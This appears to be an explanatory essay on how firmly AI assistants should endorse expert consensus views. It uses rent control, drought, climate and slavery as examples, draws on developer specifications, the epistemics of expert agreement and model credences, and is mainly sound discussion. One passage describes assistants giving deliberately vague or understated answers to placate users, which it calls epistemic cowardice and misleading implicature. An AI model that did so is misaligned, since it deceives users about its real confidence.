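# Should AI assistants voice lukewarm rather than wholehearted agreement with consensus views?

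## Confident, lukewarm or graded agreement: what the choice is

Experts largely agree on the answers to many of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A consensus view is a claim that most people with relevant expertise accept. It can differ from the position of an official body, since a ministry or a professional association may change its position years after experts in the field have changed theirs. Developers have to decide whether an assistant should state consensus views as settled fact, with some reserve, or with a firmness that varies from one view to the next.

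Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Most economists surveyed on this think it doesn't. A confident reply would be, "No, it doesn't." A lukewarm reply would be, "That seems to be the economists' view, and they may well be right." A graded reply would be, "Probably not. Most economists think it doesn't, and I find their main reason persuasive, which is that a cap on rents encourages owners to sell flats instead of letting them. I'm less sure about schemes that exempt new buildings."

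The first reply follows mirroring, the policy of stating every consensus view with full confidence. The second fits uniform lukewarm agreement, the policy of agreeing with every consensus view in the same muted way, however strong the evidence. The third is an example of graded endorsement, in which the assistant varies how strongly it agrees according to the credence that the evidence warrants. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is nine times as likely as no rain.

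Four claims, which differ a good deal in their support, are enough to tell these policies apart. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls it unequivocal that human activity has warmed the climate. It has only medium confidence that human-caused warming has increased agricultural and ecological drought in some regions. A majority of surveyed economists agree with the rent-control claim. The fourth claim, that slavery is wrong, is a moral one.

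| Consensus view | Mirroring | Uniform lukewarm agreement | Graded endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity has warmed the climate | "Yes, it has." | "That seems to be right." | "Yes, it has." |
| Human-caused warming has increased drought in some regions | "Yes, it has." | "That seems to be right." | "Probably, though the evidence is weaker than for warming itself." |
| Rent control does not improve the supply of affordable housing | "It doesn't." | "That seems to be right." | "Probably not, and here is the reason I find persuasive." |
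| Slavery is wrong | "Yes, it is." | "That seems to be right." | "Yes, it is." |

Someone who tests an assistant only on the top and bottom rows cannot tell mirroring from graded endorsement. On the middle rows alone, graded endorsement looks much like lukewarm agreement that comes with a reason.

The replies also differ in how far the assistant endorses the view. To endorse a claim is to support it as one's own judgement, rather than to report that others hold it. "Most economists think rent control does not add housing" is a report, and it stays true even if the economists are wrong. A speaker who says only this has not endorsed the economists' view. People often confuse reporting with endorsing in conversation, so a listener may mistake a report for agreement.

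Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove true. If an assistant attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims and about eighty hold up, it is calibrated at that level. An assistant can be calibrated and still give uniformly lukewarm agreement. Suppose that of a hundred consensus views, fifty deserve 98% confidence and fifty deserve 70%. About 49 of the first group and 35 of the second will turn out true, or 84 in all. An assistant that agreed wholeheartedly with every view would sound certain and be wrong about sixteen times. One that said it was "84% sure" of each would be calibrated over the set, but its users could not tell the well-supported half from the weaker half. Graded agreement therefore requires stated confidence that is calibrated and also separates well-supported claims from poorly supported ones.

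The slavery claim fits this scheme badly. No later measurement will show whether it "proved true", so nobody can score an assistant's confidence in it against outcomes. Some philosophers also doubt that moral claims are true or false in the way that claims about drought are. Yet hardly anyone would want an assistant to sound unsure about the slavery claim.

### Four things a muted tone can mean

"That seems to be right" may be honest, but at least four different states of mind could lead a speaker to say it.

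In the simplest case, lukewarm agreement expresses a lower credence. The speaker thinks the claim is true but considers it 70% likely rather than 97%. This matters to anyone about to act on the claim, because the chance of error is ten times as large, 30% rather than 3%.

A speaker may also have a fairly high credence that rests on little evidence and could easily change. If one drug has helped 8 of 10 patients and another has helped 800 of 1,000, a doctor who goes by the record alone gives each a 0.8 chance of helping the next patient. If each drug then fails five patients in a row, the first record falls to 8 of 15, or about 0.53, while the second becomes 800 of 1,005, which is still about 0.80. Philosophers say that the credence in the second drug is more resilient. A doctor who reported only the initial 0.8 would leave out this difference, which is the information most likely to matter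 in a year's time. The IPCC's "medium confidence" is closer to a statement about resilience than to a probability, since the panel bases its confidence levels on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts.

People sometimes sound lukewarm about a conclusion they accept because they find the argument for it weak. A historian who hears that slavery was wrong because plantations were inefficient might answer coolly, "Well, yes, it was wrong." She has no doubt that it was wrong, but she thinks inefficiency is a poor reason, because slavery would have been just as wrong on a profitable plantation. An economist could likewise accept the majority view on rent control while finding the textbook argument for it too simple.

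Then there is deference. The speaker has not looked into the matter and is going by what the experts say. That can justify a high credence, 0.95 or more where the experts are reliable, so the muted tone here is a kind of modesty about the speaker's own contribution. It matters to the tenant because agreement from someone who has only deferred is not a second opinion. If she adds the assistant's "yes" to the economists' "yes", she has counted the economists twice. (Whether a language model has any judgement of its own to add is a separate matter.)

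So four speakers with credences of 0.70, a shaky 0.80, 0.99 and 0.95 could all say "That seems to be right", and the tenant could not tell which of them she was talking to. Depending on the speaker, she might need to allow for the view being wrong, wait for better studies, look for a better argument, or read the economists herself. A few more words would tell her which speaker she had: "I'd say about 70% likely", "likely, but on only a handful of studies", "true, though not for the usual reason", or "I'm going by what economists report". Readers don't all interpret such phrases the same way, and how they interpret them in practice is an empirical question.

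Worse, she could suspect that the assistant has a firm view and is keeping it vague because rent control is politically sensitive. Developers have written rules about this kind of deliberate vagueness too.

### What developers and the US government ask for

Anthropic sets out how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave in a document that it also uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. By that standard, a lukewarm answer about human-caused warming is a fault of the same kind as an overconfident answer about drought.

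Other parts of the document support different answers. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to encourage people to think for themselves. This is because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They name a homogenization of views as one of the dangers. They add that Claude may still share its views and say that some things are false, and that it can keep an opinion to itself and remain honest. But it may not give deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, which they call epistemic cowardice. They expect it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They also count misleading implicature, in which a true statement suggests something false, as a form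 of deception. A muted "that seems to be right" about a claim the model has no real doubts about would come close to this kind of deception.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, most recently revised on 29 October 2026. In the October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025), OpenAI tells the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, the model should lay out the relevant context without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which the model should clearly say is wrong. Where no valid opposing view exists, OpenAI wants a straight answer without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". Its example is a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

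OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and should be more explicit when it is less sure or an error would be more serious. By default, it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. But "I think" is an ambiguous way to express uncertainty, because people also use it to mark a claim as their own.

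OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It added that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the model should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where it can.

The order looks like a policy for consensus views, but it leaves the main quantity open. Let *p* be the model's credence in a claim. Let *a* be what the assistant gains by being confident instead of hedged when the claim is true, and *b* what it loses by being confident instead of hedged when the claim is false. Confidence does better on average when

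*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

OpenAI's ranking implies only that *a* and *b* are both positive, so two developers could accept it and still build assistants that sound very different. If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the assistant should flatly assert any consensus view it finds more likely than not, which is close to mirroring. If a confident error loses nine times as much as a confident success gains, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the drought finding might well fall below it. At ninety-nine to one, the threshold is 0.99, and the assistant would hedge on a good deal of ordinary science.

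Accounts of the change only partly show how much of this survives in the current Spec. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists approaching questions objectively among the stronger defaults that OpenAI kept. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from guesses about what they want to hear. The summary does not mention the ranking or the advice against percentages, so it is safest to treat both as OpenAI's position in 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with an earlier one line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the two philosophically and practically similar. That makes a reversal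 on these points unlikely, though still possible.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing its standing instructions for Grok in May 2025. It told Grok at that time to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 it added that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of earlier Groks, of Musk or of xAI. The company has rewritten these prompts repeatedly, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of its approach than of what Grok runs on today. Both lines concern where agreement should come from. A Grok that checked the evidence on warming and then agreed without reservation would be obeying them.

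President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The White House budget office followed with guidance for agencies in December. The truth-seeking principle requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle says developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

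None of these sources supports uniform lukewarm agreement. Anthropic rules out understated confidence, OpenAI ruled out needless qualification, and the federal principle ties admitting uncertainty to gaps or conflicts in the information. Mirroring does a little better, because an assistant that always repeats the best-supported scientific position will often satisfy OpenAI's rule on factual questions. But it fails Anthropic's rule when the experts' case is weaker than their agreement suggests.

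The rules give different results for the drought finding. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb, an assistant should mention the uncertainty to a farmer who asks before paying for irrigation, but could perhaps give a plain yes to a pupil revising for a quiz. Anthropic also has Claude acknowledge uncertainty "when relevant", so Claude can explain more to one than to the other, but it should convey the same confidence to both.

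Rent control is a harder case because it raises both a factual question and a political one. OpenAI asked the model to give each perspective attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but did not say what to do when a view is widely accepted and has much less evidence behind it. Under Anthropic's rules, "Most economists think it doesn't" fully answers a tenant who asked what economists think. If she asked whether the claim is true, the same sentence might be proper restraint about promoting an opinion or it might be epistemic cowardice, depending on why the model stopped there, which she can't tell from the answer.

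Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers, and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older example of tall people and sports has the same problem. It shows that a model should sometimes answer plainly, which few people doubted, but not how to handle a finding of medium confidence.

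## How much an expert consensus is worth as evidence

To answer the tenant with the right firmness, an assistant has to turn "most economists think it doesn't" into a credence, an estimate of how likely that view is to be right. That means working out who counts as an expert, what share of them agree and on exactly what, how independently they reached their views, what evidence they share, and whether evidence could settle the question at all.

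Evidence can't settle some disagreements. If every chef in Paris likes olives, that doesn't show that someone who dislikes them is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement distinguishes such matters of taste from disputes where there is a fact of the matter, or where the parties can reasonably think there is. Rent control raises questions of both kinds. Its effect on the number of rental homes is a matter of fact, but whether letting existing tenants stay put justifies a smaller number is not. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, a review of research on the policy, calls the worth of some of its other effects, such as lower inequality, a matter of "political value judgements rather than economics". Agreement among economists is therefore much stronger evidence about the number of homes than about what a city should do.

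### Which experts, and what they agreed to

The usual source for the economists' view is a 2012 poll by the University of Chicago's IGM Forum, now the Clark Center Forum, which polls a panel of prominent economists at American universities. It asked whether they agreed that limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing over three decades. PolicyEd's *Knowledge Base* reports that 95% disagreed and 1% agreed, while Current Affairs' *Rent Control Is Fine, Actually* reports that 81% disagreed.

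Both figures are probably right, because the Clark Center Forum publishes two tallies of each poll, as its *Methodology* explains. The unweighted tally gives percentages of the whole panel, including members who did not answer. The weighted tally leaves out those members and weights each answer by the economist's confidence in it, from 1 to 10.

The level of agreement reported can depend a good deal on how the answers are counted. In *Housing in New York*, a later Clark Center Forum poll, the panel considered whether a four-year rent freeze on the city's rent-stabilised flats would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Of 45 members, 32 disagreed, 6 were uncertain, 3 agreed and 4 did not answer. Disagreement was therefore 71% of the whole panel, 78% of those who answered, or 87% when answers are weighted by confidence. The weighted share is the highest because the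 economists who disagreed rated their confidence at 7 on average, and the uncertain ones at about 3. An assistant that reported "87% of economists" would be mistaking a confidence-weighted share for a share of people.

Weighting answers by confidence makes sense, since not everyone on a panel of economists is an expert on rent control. In 2012 Jonathan Levin of Stanford commented that he was sceptical but did not know enough about the programmes to have a very informed view. But confidence is only a rough guide to knowledge, because people rate their own. Polling only specialists has a different drawback, because people tend to enter a field because they already accept its premises. Astrologers, for example, agree that the planets influence character. Unlike astrologers, climate scientists have a record of getting things right that outsiders can check.

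The exact wording of the claim matters as well. An economist who denies that rent control has improved supply may think it has reduced supply or made no difference. Of the 16 studies of supply that Kholodilin found, 12 reported a fall, 3 no effect and 1 a rise. So 15 of the 16 fit the claim that rent control does not improve supply, but only 12 fit the stronger claim that it reduces supply. *A visual essay in housing economics* cites a 1992 survey in which 93% of the American economists surveyed accepted a claim of the stronger kind, that rent ceilings reduce the quantity and quality of housing.

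The word "affordable" is a bigger problem. Studies of supply generally count rental homes, whatever the rent. In Kholodilin's review, 56 of the 65 studies of controlled rents found that control lowered them. A city could therefore end up with fewer rental homes but more cheap ones, at least for a time. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley answered "uncertain" in the New York poll for much the same reason, since he expected sitting tenants to gain and people looking for a flat to lose. Other economists defend such policies outright, as Mason (2026) defended the New York freeze in *At Vox, a Conversation on Rent Control*.

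### A hundred opinions and five lines of evidence

Suppose that 97 of 100 experts accept a claim. The standard way to work out how sure this should make an outsider is to start with her prior odds, the odds she would give the claim before hearing from the experts, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the experts' answers if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false.

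Take an expert who is right 60% of the time. She says "yes" to a true claim with probability 0.6 and to a false one with probability 0.4, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each "no" divides them by 1.5. If the experts judge independently, so that one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely, the 3 dissenters cancel 3 of the 97, and the ratio for the whole group is

1.5⁹⁷ ÷ 1.5³ = 1.5⁹⁴ ≈ 36,000,000,000,000,000.

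With even prior odds, the outsider should be all but certain.

If 100 independent experts were each right 60% of the time, they would split roughly 60 to 40 on a true claim, and the chance that 97 or more would accept it is about three in a billion billion. Agreement that lopsided is therefore good evidence against the assumptions behind the calculation. Either each expert is much more than 60% likely to be right on this question, or their judgments aren't independent because they rely on the same things.

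Now suppose that all hundred opinions rest on the same five independent lines of evidence, each of which leads to the right answer 60% of the time. All five favour the claim, and the 3 dissenters have misread them. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and a prior credence of 50% rises to 88%. Asking another nine hundred experts who rely on the same five lines of evidence would not raise it further.

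Better evidence would. The credences below assume even prior odds and lines of evidence that all agree.

| Independent lines of evidence | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.999% |

The result also depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand. Someone who gave it only a 10% chance would reach 46%, not 88%, after five of the weaker lines of evidence.

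Even the right-hand column overstates the strength of the evidence if one flaw, such as a faulty instrument that everyone used, could run through all of it. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would have produced agreement on this claim even if it were false, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20. An assistant that starts from even odds can then be no more than about 95% sure. It can say "99% sure" because of a consensus only if it puts the chance of such a flaw at about 1% or less.

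The idea that large numbers make a group reliable goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem assumes a majority vote between two options by voters who are independent and competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. Under these conditions, a jury's chance of reaching the right verdict rises toward certainty as the jury grows. If voters are right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time, among five 68%, and among 101 about 98%. If voters are right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

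Real voters and experts share evidence, so they are not independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem with more defensible premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. For example, suppose the available data favour the right answer 90% of the time and each expert reads the data correctly 80% of the time. One expert is then right 74% of the time, because she can read good data correctly (0.9 × 0.8) or misread misleading data (0.1 × 0.2). A very large majority will almost never misread the data, so it is right about 90% of the time, and adding more experts cannot raise its accuracy above 90%.

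The same case explains the tension between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann call fundamental in *Jury Theorems*. Experts can be treated as independent if we hold the data fixed, because the only errors left to vary are their separate misreadings. But when the data are misleading, most experts will be wrong, so they no longer count as competent.

The philosophers Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly take opposing sides on how to respond to disagreement in general, but both hold that the number of people who share a view counts for little unless they reached it independently. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that it is hard to say what kind of dependence would make an opinion worthless as evidence. A scientist who learned a claim from a colleague, for example, may still have checked the colleague's reasoning, looked for errors and taken responsibility for the result.

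A simple calculation supports Lackey's point. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and his student believes whatever he tells her, her agreement adds no evidence because it was certain in advance. If she instead checks his work, always accepting his true claims and catching half of his false ones, her agreement is twice as probable when a claim is true as when it is false, and it raises the credence in the claim from 60% to 75%. Agreement from an independent stranger who is right 60% of the time would raise it only to 69%, so the student's opinion is worth more than the stranger's even though it depends heavily on her teacher's.

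*Belief dependence* (2019) turns this into a general test of whether one should have expected the experts to reach the same conclusion. If twenty people were certain in advance to agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as the belief of one of them. Developers can apply this test in practice because they can often guess who would have agreed regardless.

In *When is consensus knowledge based*, Miller notes that researchers may agree for many reasons, including a common enemy or a shared bias. He argues that a consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation of it. This is more likely when the researchers mean the same thing by the claim, different kinds of evidence seem to support it, and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds. The last two conditions have an effect similar to independence in the arithmetic, since they make a single shared mistake a worse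 explanation of the agreement.

Several kinds of evidence support human-caused warming. Thermometers, satellites and ocean buoys have all recorded warming, and glaciers have shrunk. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which is the pattern expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. A single error is unlikely to explain all of these results, so the case for human-caused warming hardly depends on the share of scientists who agree.

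The consensus against rent control has less evidence behind it. Several economists in the 2012 poll appealed to theory in their comments. Richard Schmalensee of MIT, for example, wrote that the poll's statement was wrong unless all the textbooks were. Economists who learned the same model of price controls from the same textbooks share one line of evidence. But some of the best data came after the poll. Fortune (2025) cites a 2018 study by Rebecca Diamond and colleagues at Stanford, who found that after San Francisco expanded rent control in the 1990s, rental supply fell by 15% as landlords converted flats for sale or for their own use. The economists polled in 2012 could not have relied on that study, so it is a partly separate check on the textbook view.

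An assistant might treat the theory as favouring the claim by three to one and the studies, taken together, as favouring it by four to one. Even odds would then become twelve to one, or 92%. Both ratios are judgements, and the sixteen studies are not fully independent, because some cover the same cities. Nine of the 10 published studies found a fall in supply, compared with 12 of all 16, which may mean that journals favour the expected result. A probability near 90% fits "probably not" much better than a flat "no", and it should be lower for schemes that exempt new buildings.

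### How climate scientists and doctors grade agreement

The IPCC has written rules for turning thousands of studies into statements that governments can use. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scheme used for that report and for the sixth, which contains the drought finding. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

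The grid distinguishes high agreement on robust evidence from high agreement on limited evidence, which the percentage of experts who agree cannot do. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, which preserves some independence.

The IPCC has a separate scale for probabilities. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. Confidence levels have no such ranges, and Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret them as probabilities. An assistant may have its own credence in the drought finding, perhaps 0.8, but it would misreport the panel if it said the IPCC considers the finding 80% likely. Their guidance also warns against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

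Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state findings as plain fact where evidence and understanding are overwhelming, and the IPCC does this for human-caused warming. However, Circle of Blue, a water news outlet, reported that the drought finding has only medium confidence.

The drought finding is easy to misquote because the IPCC attaches different confidence levels to similar sentences. In its chapter on extremes, the IPCC has high confidence that more regions will see increases in agricultural and ecological drought as warming continues. That is a projection, whereas the medium-confidence finding is about what has already happened. The IPCC also uses "drought" in a technical sense when it estimates how often such droughts occur, counting years in which soil moisture falls below the 10th percentile for 1850–1900. A farmer who asks whether climate change "causes drought" could be asking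 about the past, the future, rainfall or soil, and the assistant should work out which before it chooses a tone.

Many medical bodies, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE, which separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A guideline panel rates the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and most observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small samples, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Medical reviewers use the same ratings. In a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, Di Pietrantonj and colleagues found no association between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. They rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate, one level above where most observational studies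 start.

The panel's recommendation is either strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that most would but many would not. Strong recommendations usually, but not always, need good evidence. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin is bleeding into the brain, doctors will strongly recommend reversing the drug even when there is little direct evidence, because the patient may otherwise die.

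Separating evidence from advice is useful outside medicine too, including for the four example claims. If a dry year would ruin the farmer, she might be wise to pay for irrigation on a medium-confidence finding. An assistant could tell her so firmly without sounding any surer that human activity caused the last drought. Even if the effect of rent control on supply were certain, advice on it would depend on a city's priorities, since a city that cares most about its current tenants could reasonably accept fewer rental homes.

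### When an official body leaves the experts

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies had found "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. The agency rewrote the page in November 2025. *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (National Memo, 2025), a sharply partisan account, reports that the change astonished the CDC's own scientists. The new text calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility (quoted in Pezzulo, 2026, *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*). The agency changed the page again in July 2026 but kept that position (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*).

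Expert opinion did not change when the website did. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, still described the science as clear in *Vaccines don't cause autism. Here's how we know* (2026). So an assistant that mirrors expert consensus and one that mirrors official bodies now give opposite answers to a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism. A developer who tells an assistant to trust government health pages will change its answer without meaning to.

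How much the CDC's change should lower anyone's confidence in the consensus depends on how much more probable the change would have been if vaccines did cause autism than if they didn't. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had linked vaccines to autism for many years before he became health secretary, in charge of the department that runs the CDC. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) says its writer "knew this was coming". Suppose the probability of the change was 0.9 if vaccines cause autism and 0.8 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and a credence of 0.0010 that vaccines cause autism rises to 0.0011.

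New data would be a reason to reconsider the consensus, but Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in August, in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

The CDC's argument also relies on a standard that no claim of this kind could meet, because a study can put an upper limit on the size of an effect but can't show that the effect is exactly zero. Pezzulo illustrates this by remarking that studies also haven't ruled out her having ridden Godzilla to the supermarket during the Trojan War. A good answer to the parent would be, "No. Researchers have looked for a link in large studies and haven't found one. The CDC's website has said otherwise since November 2025, but the agency hasn't produced new evidence of a link." The answer mentions the website because the parent may well have seen it and would otherwise wonder whether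 the website or the assistant was out of date.

Official bodies sometimes know more than outside experts. A drug regulator that withdraws a medicine may have seen confidential safety data, so an assistant should take the decision seriously even before the reasons are public. To judge whether evidence prompted the decision, the assistant can check whether the agency has released data, whether its scientists support the change, and whether regulators in other countries have followed.

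### Moral agreement

Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but the agreement is a poor reason to believe it. For much of recorded history most educated people accepted slavery, and Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. A poll of scholars in ancient Athens would have found a consensus that slavery was acceptable. Those scholars belonged to the class that benefited from slavery, and the poll would have left out the slaves. Miller's condition about varied backgrounds guards against this flaw.

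Today's agreement is broader, and philosophers who start from very different theories agree that slavery is wrong. Utilitarians point to the suffering it causes, Kantians to the use of people as mere tools, and contractualists to rules that no slave could reasonably accept. These arguments aren't quite independent evidence, because philosophers test their theories against firm judgements such as this one. They would have abandoned or repaired a theory that permitted slavery, so it was predictable that every surviving theory would condemn it.

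Philosophers also dispute whether anyone should defer to others on moral questions. Few people mind if a friend believes that a bridge is safe because an engineer told her so, but it seems odder if she believes that eating meat is wrong only because an ethicist told her so. Alison Hills explains this by saying that a moral agent needs to understand why an act is wrong, so that she can apply the reason to new cases and act on it, and that testimony rarely gives her this understanding. Sarah McGrath adds that moral experts are hard to identify, because people have to rely on their own moral judgements to check a moral adviser, whereas they can check a weather forecaster against the weather.

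David Enoch defends deference by arguing that if a friend is more reliable than you are about a decision that could wrong someone, insisting on your own judgement exposes that person to extra risk for the sake of your independence. Paulina Sliwa points out that people ask for moral advice all the time, often because they know that self-interest or anger has distorted their view. Both arguments are strongest when someone has to act soon and has good reason to trust the adviser, and weaker when someone is trying to decide whether eating meat is wrong.

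The dispute hardly affects the slavery claim, because nobody needs to defer to experts on it. A user can see for herself that it is wrong to own, sell and beat people, and an assistant can say "Yes, it is" for the same reasons. On eating meat, the reasons are more evenly matched. Counting how many ethicists accept the conclusion would settle little, and the user will get more from their arguments.

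## Whether the model has a judgement of its own to report

Suppose an assistant tells the tenant, "Most economists think rent control doesn't improve supply, and I agree." Whether "and I agree" gives the tenant more reason to believe the claim depends on how likely the assistant would have been to disagree if the economists were wrong. If it would have agreed regardless, like the student who believes whatever her teacher tells her, the tenant should be no surer than before.

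"I agree" also sounds like a report of a state of mind, as if the assistant had its own degree of confidence in the claim and had compared it with the economists'. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have such states.

### Do language models have credences?

Researchers who test language models often write that a model is, say, 75% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that these researchers generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Some of the evidence comes from probes, small separate networks that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, so the model's internal states must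 carry some information about truth. But a state can carry this information without being a belief, and even if it is a belief, it need not come in degrees.

Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that researchers know how to measure them. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. But a language model generates text by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one at random, so it might give a different number if asked again.

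Asking a hundred times and counting the answers avoids this problem, but the counts depend on settings that the user controls, such as the temperature, which sets how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, it will say "yes" about 94% of the time at 0.5 and about 67% at 2, although the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens. They still see no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.

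Another method is to read the probability the model assigns to "yes". But a model can also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely", and rewording the question without changing its meaning shifts the probabilities.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues are more optimistic in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). They define a model's credence in a claim as the probability it gives to all forms of "yes", divided by the probability it gives to all forms of "yes" and "no" combined. If a model asked about the drought finding gives 0.60 to forms of "yes", 0.20 to forms of "no" and 0.20 to evasions, its credence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

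Keeling and Street reject the same formula because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave these replies out on purpose. They treat "I'm quite sure" as agreement plus a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and they want to be able to check whether that comment matches the credence. A developer who wants graded endorsement has to make the same check, which would be partly circular if the hedges had helped to define the credence.

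Hofweber and colleagues treat a belief as a state that is supposed to be true. In their view, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states only have to help it match the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers may turn some of these states into beliefs. They acknowledge the objection that human raters can only reward what they take to be true. This is a serious worry for consensus views, since raters who accept the consensus will reward agreement with it even where it is mistaken.

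If a model aims at truth, its credences should at least follow the rules of probability. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 in the drought finding and 0.5 in the finding's negation, which add up to more than 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This model scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if the finding is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that credences which break the rules of probability can always be improved on in this way.

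A credence stable enough to report would stay much the same when someone rewords or repeats the question. It would also be consistent with the model's credence in the opposite claim, and it would change when the model receives new evidence. Developers can test for all of this without settling whether the model has a mind.

The tenant doesn't need to settle this dispute either, since a barometer's reading is evidence about rain even though the barometer has no beliefs. The dispute matters more for honesty, because Anthropic's rule against conveying more or less confidence than Claude has makes sense only if Claude has some degree of confidence. Calibration is a weaker requirement. As Keeling and Street note, researchers in the field recognise that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Such a model would be a good guide for a tenant who had never heard what economists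 think, but a tenant who already knew would not be getting a second opinion.

### Repeating what the texts say

A model may simply be imitating the consensus, because it learns from texts that record it. A model that answers at once has probably not weighed the evidence. Its answer more likely comes from what similar texts said, especially the kinds of source that its training rewarded. People also repeat conclusions without checking the evidence, and most of those who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have never read the proof. A model that combines many good sources may well be more accurate than a typical one of them, but it is still combining human opinions.

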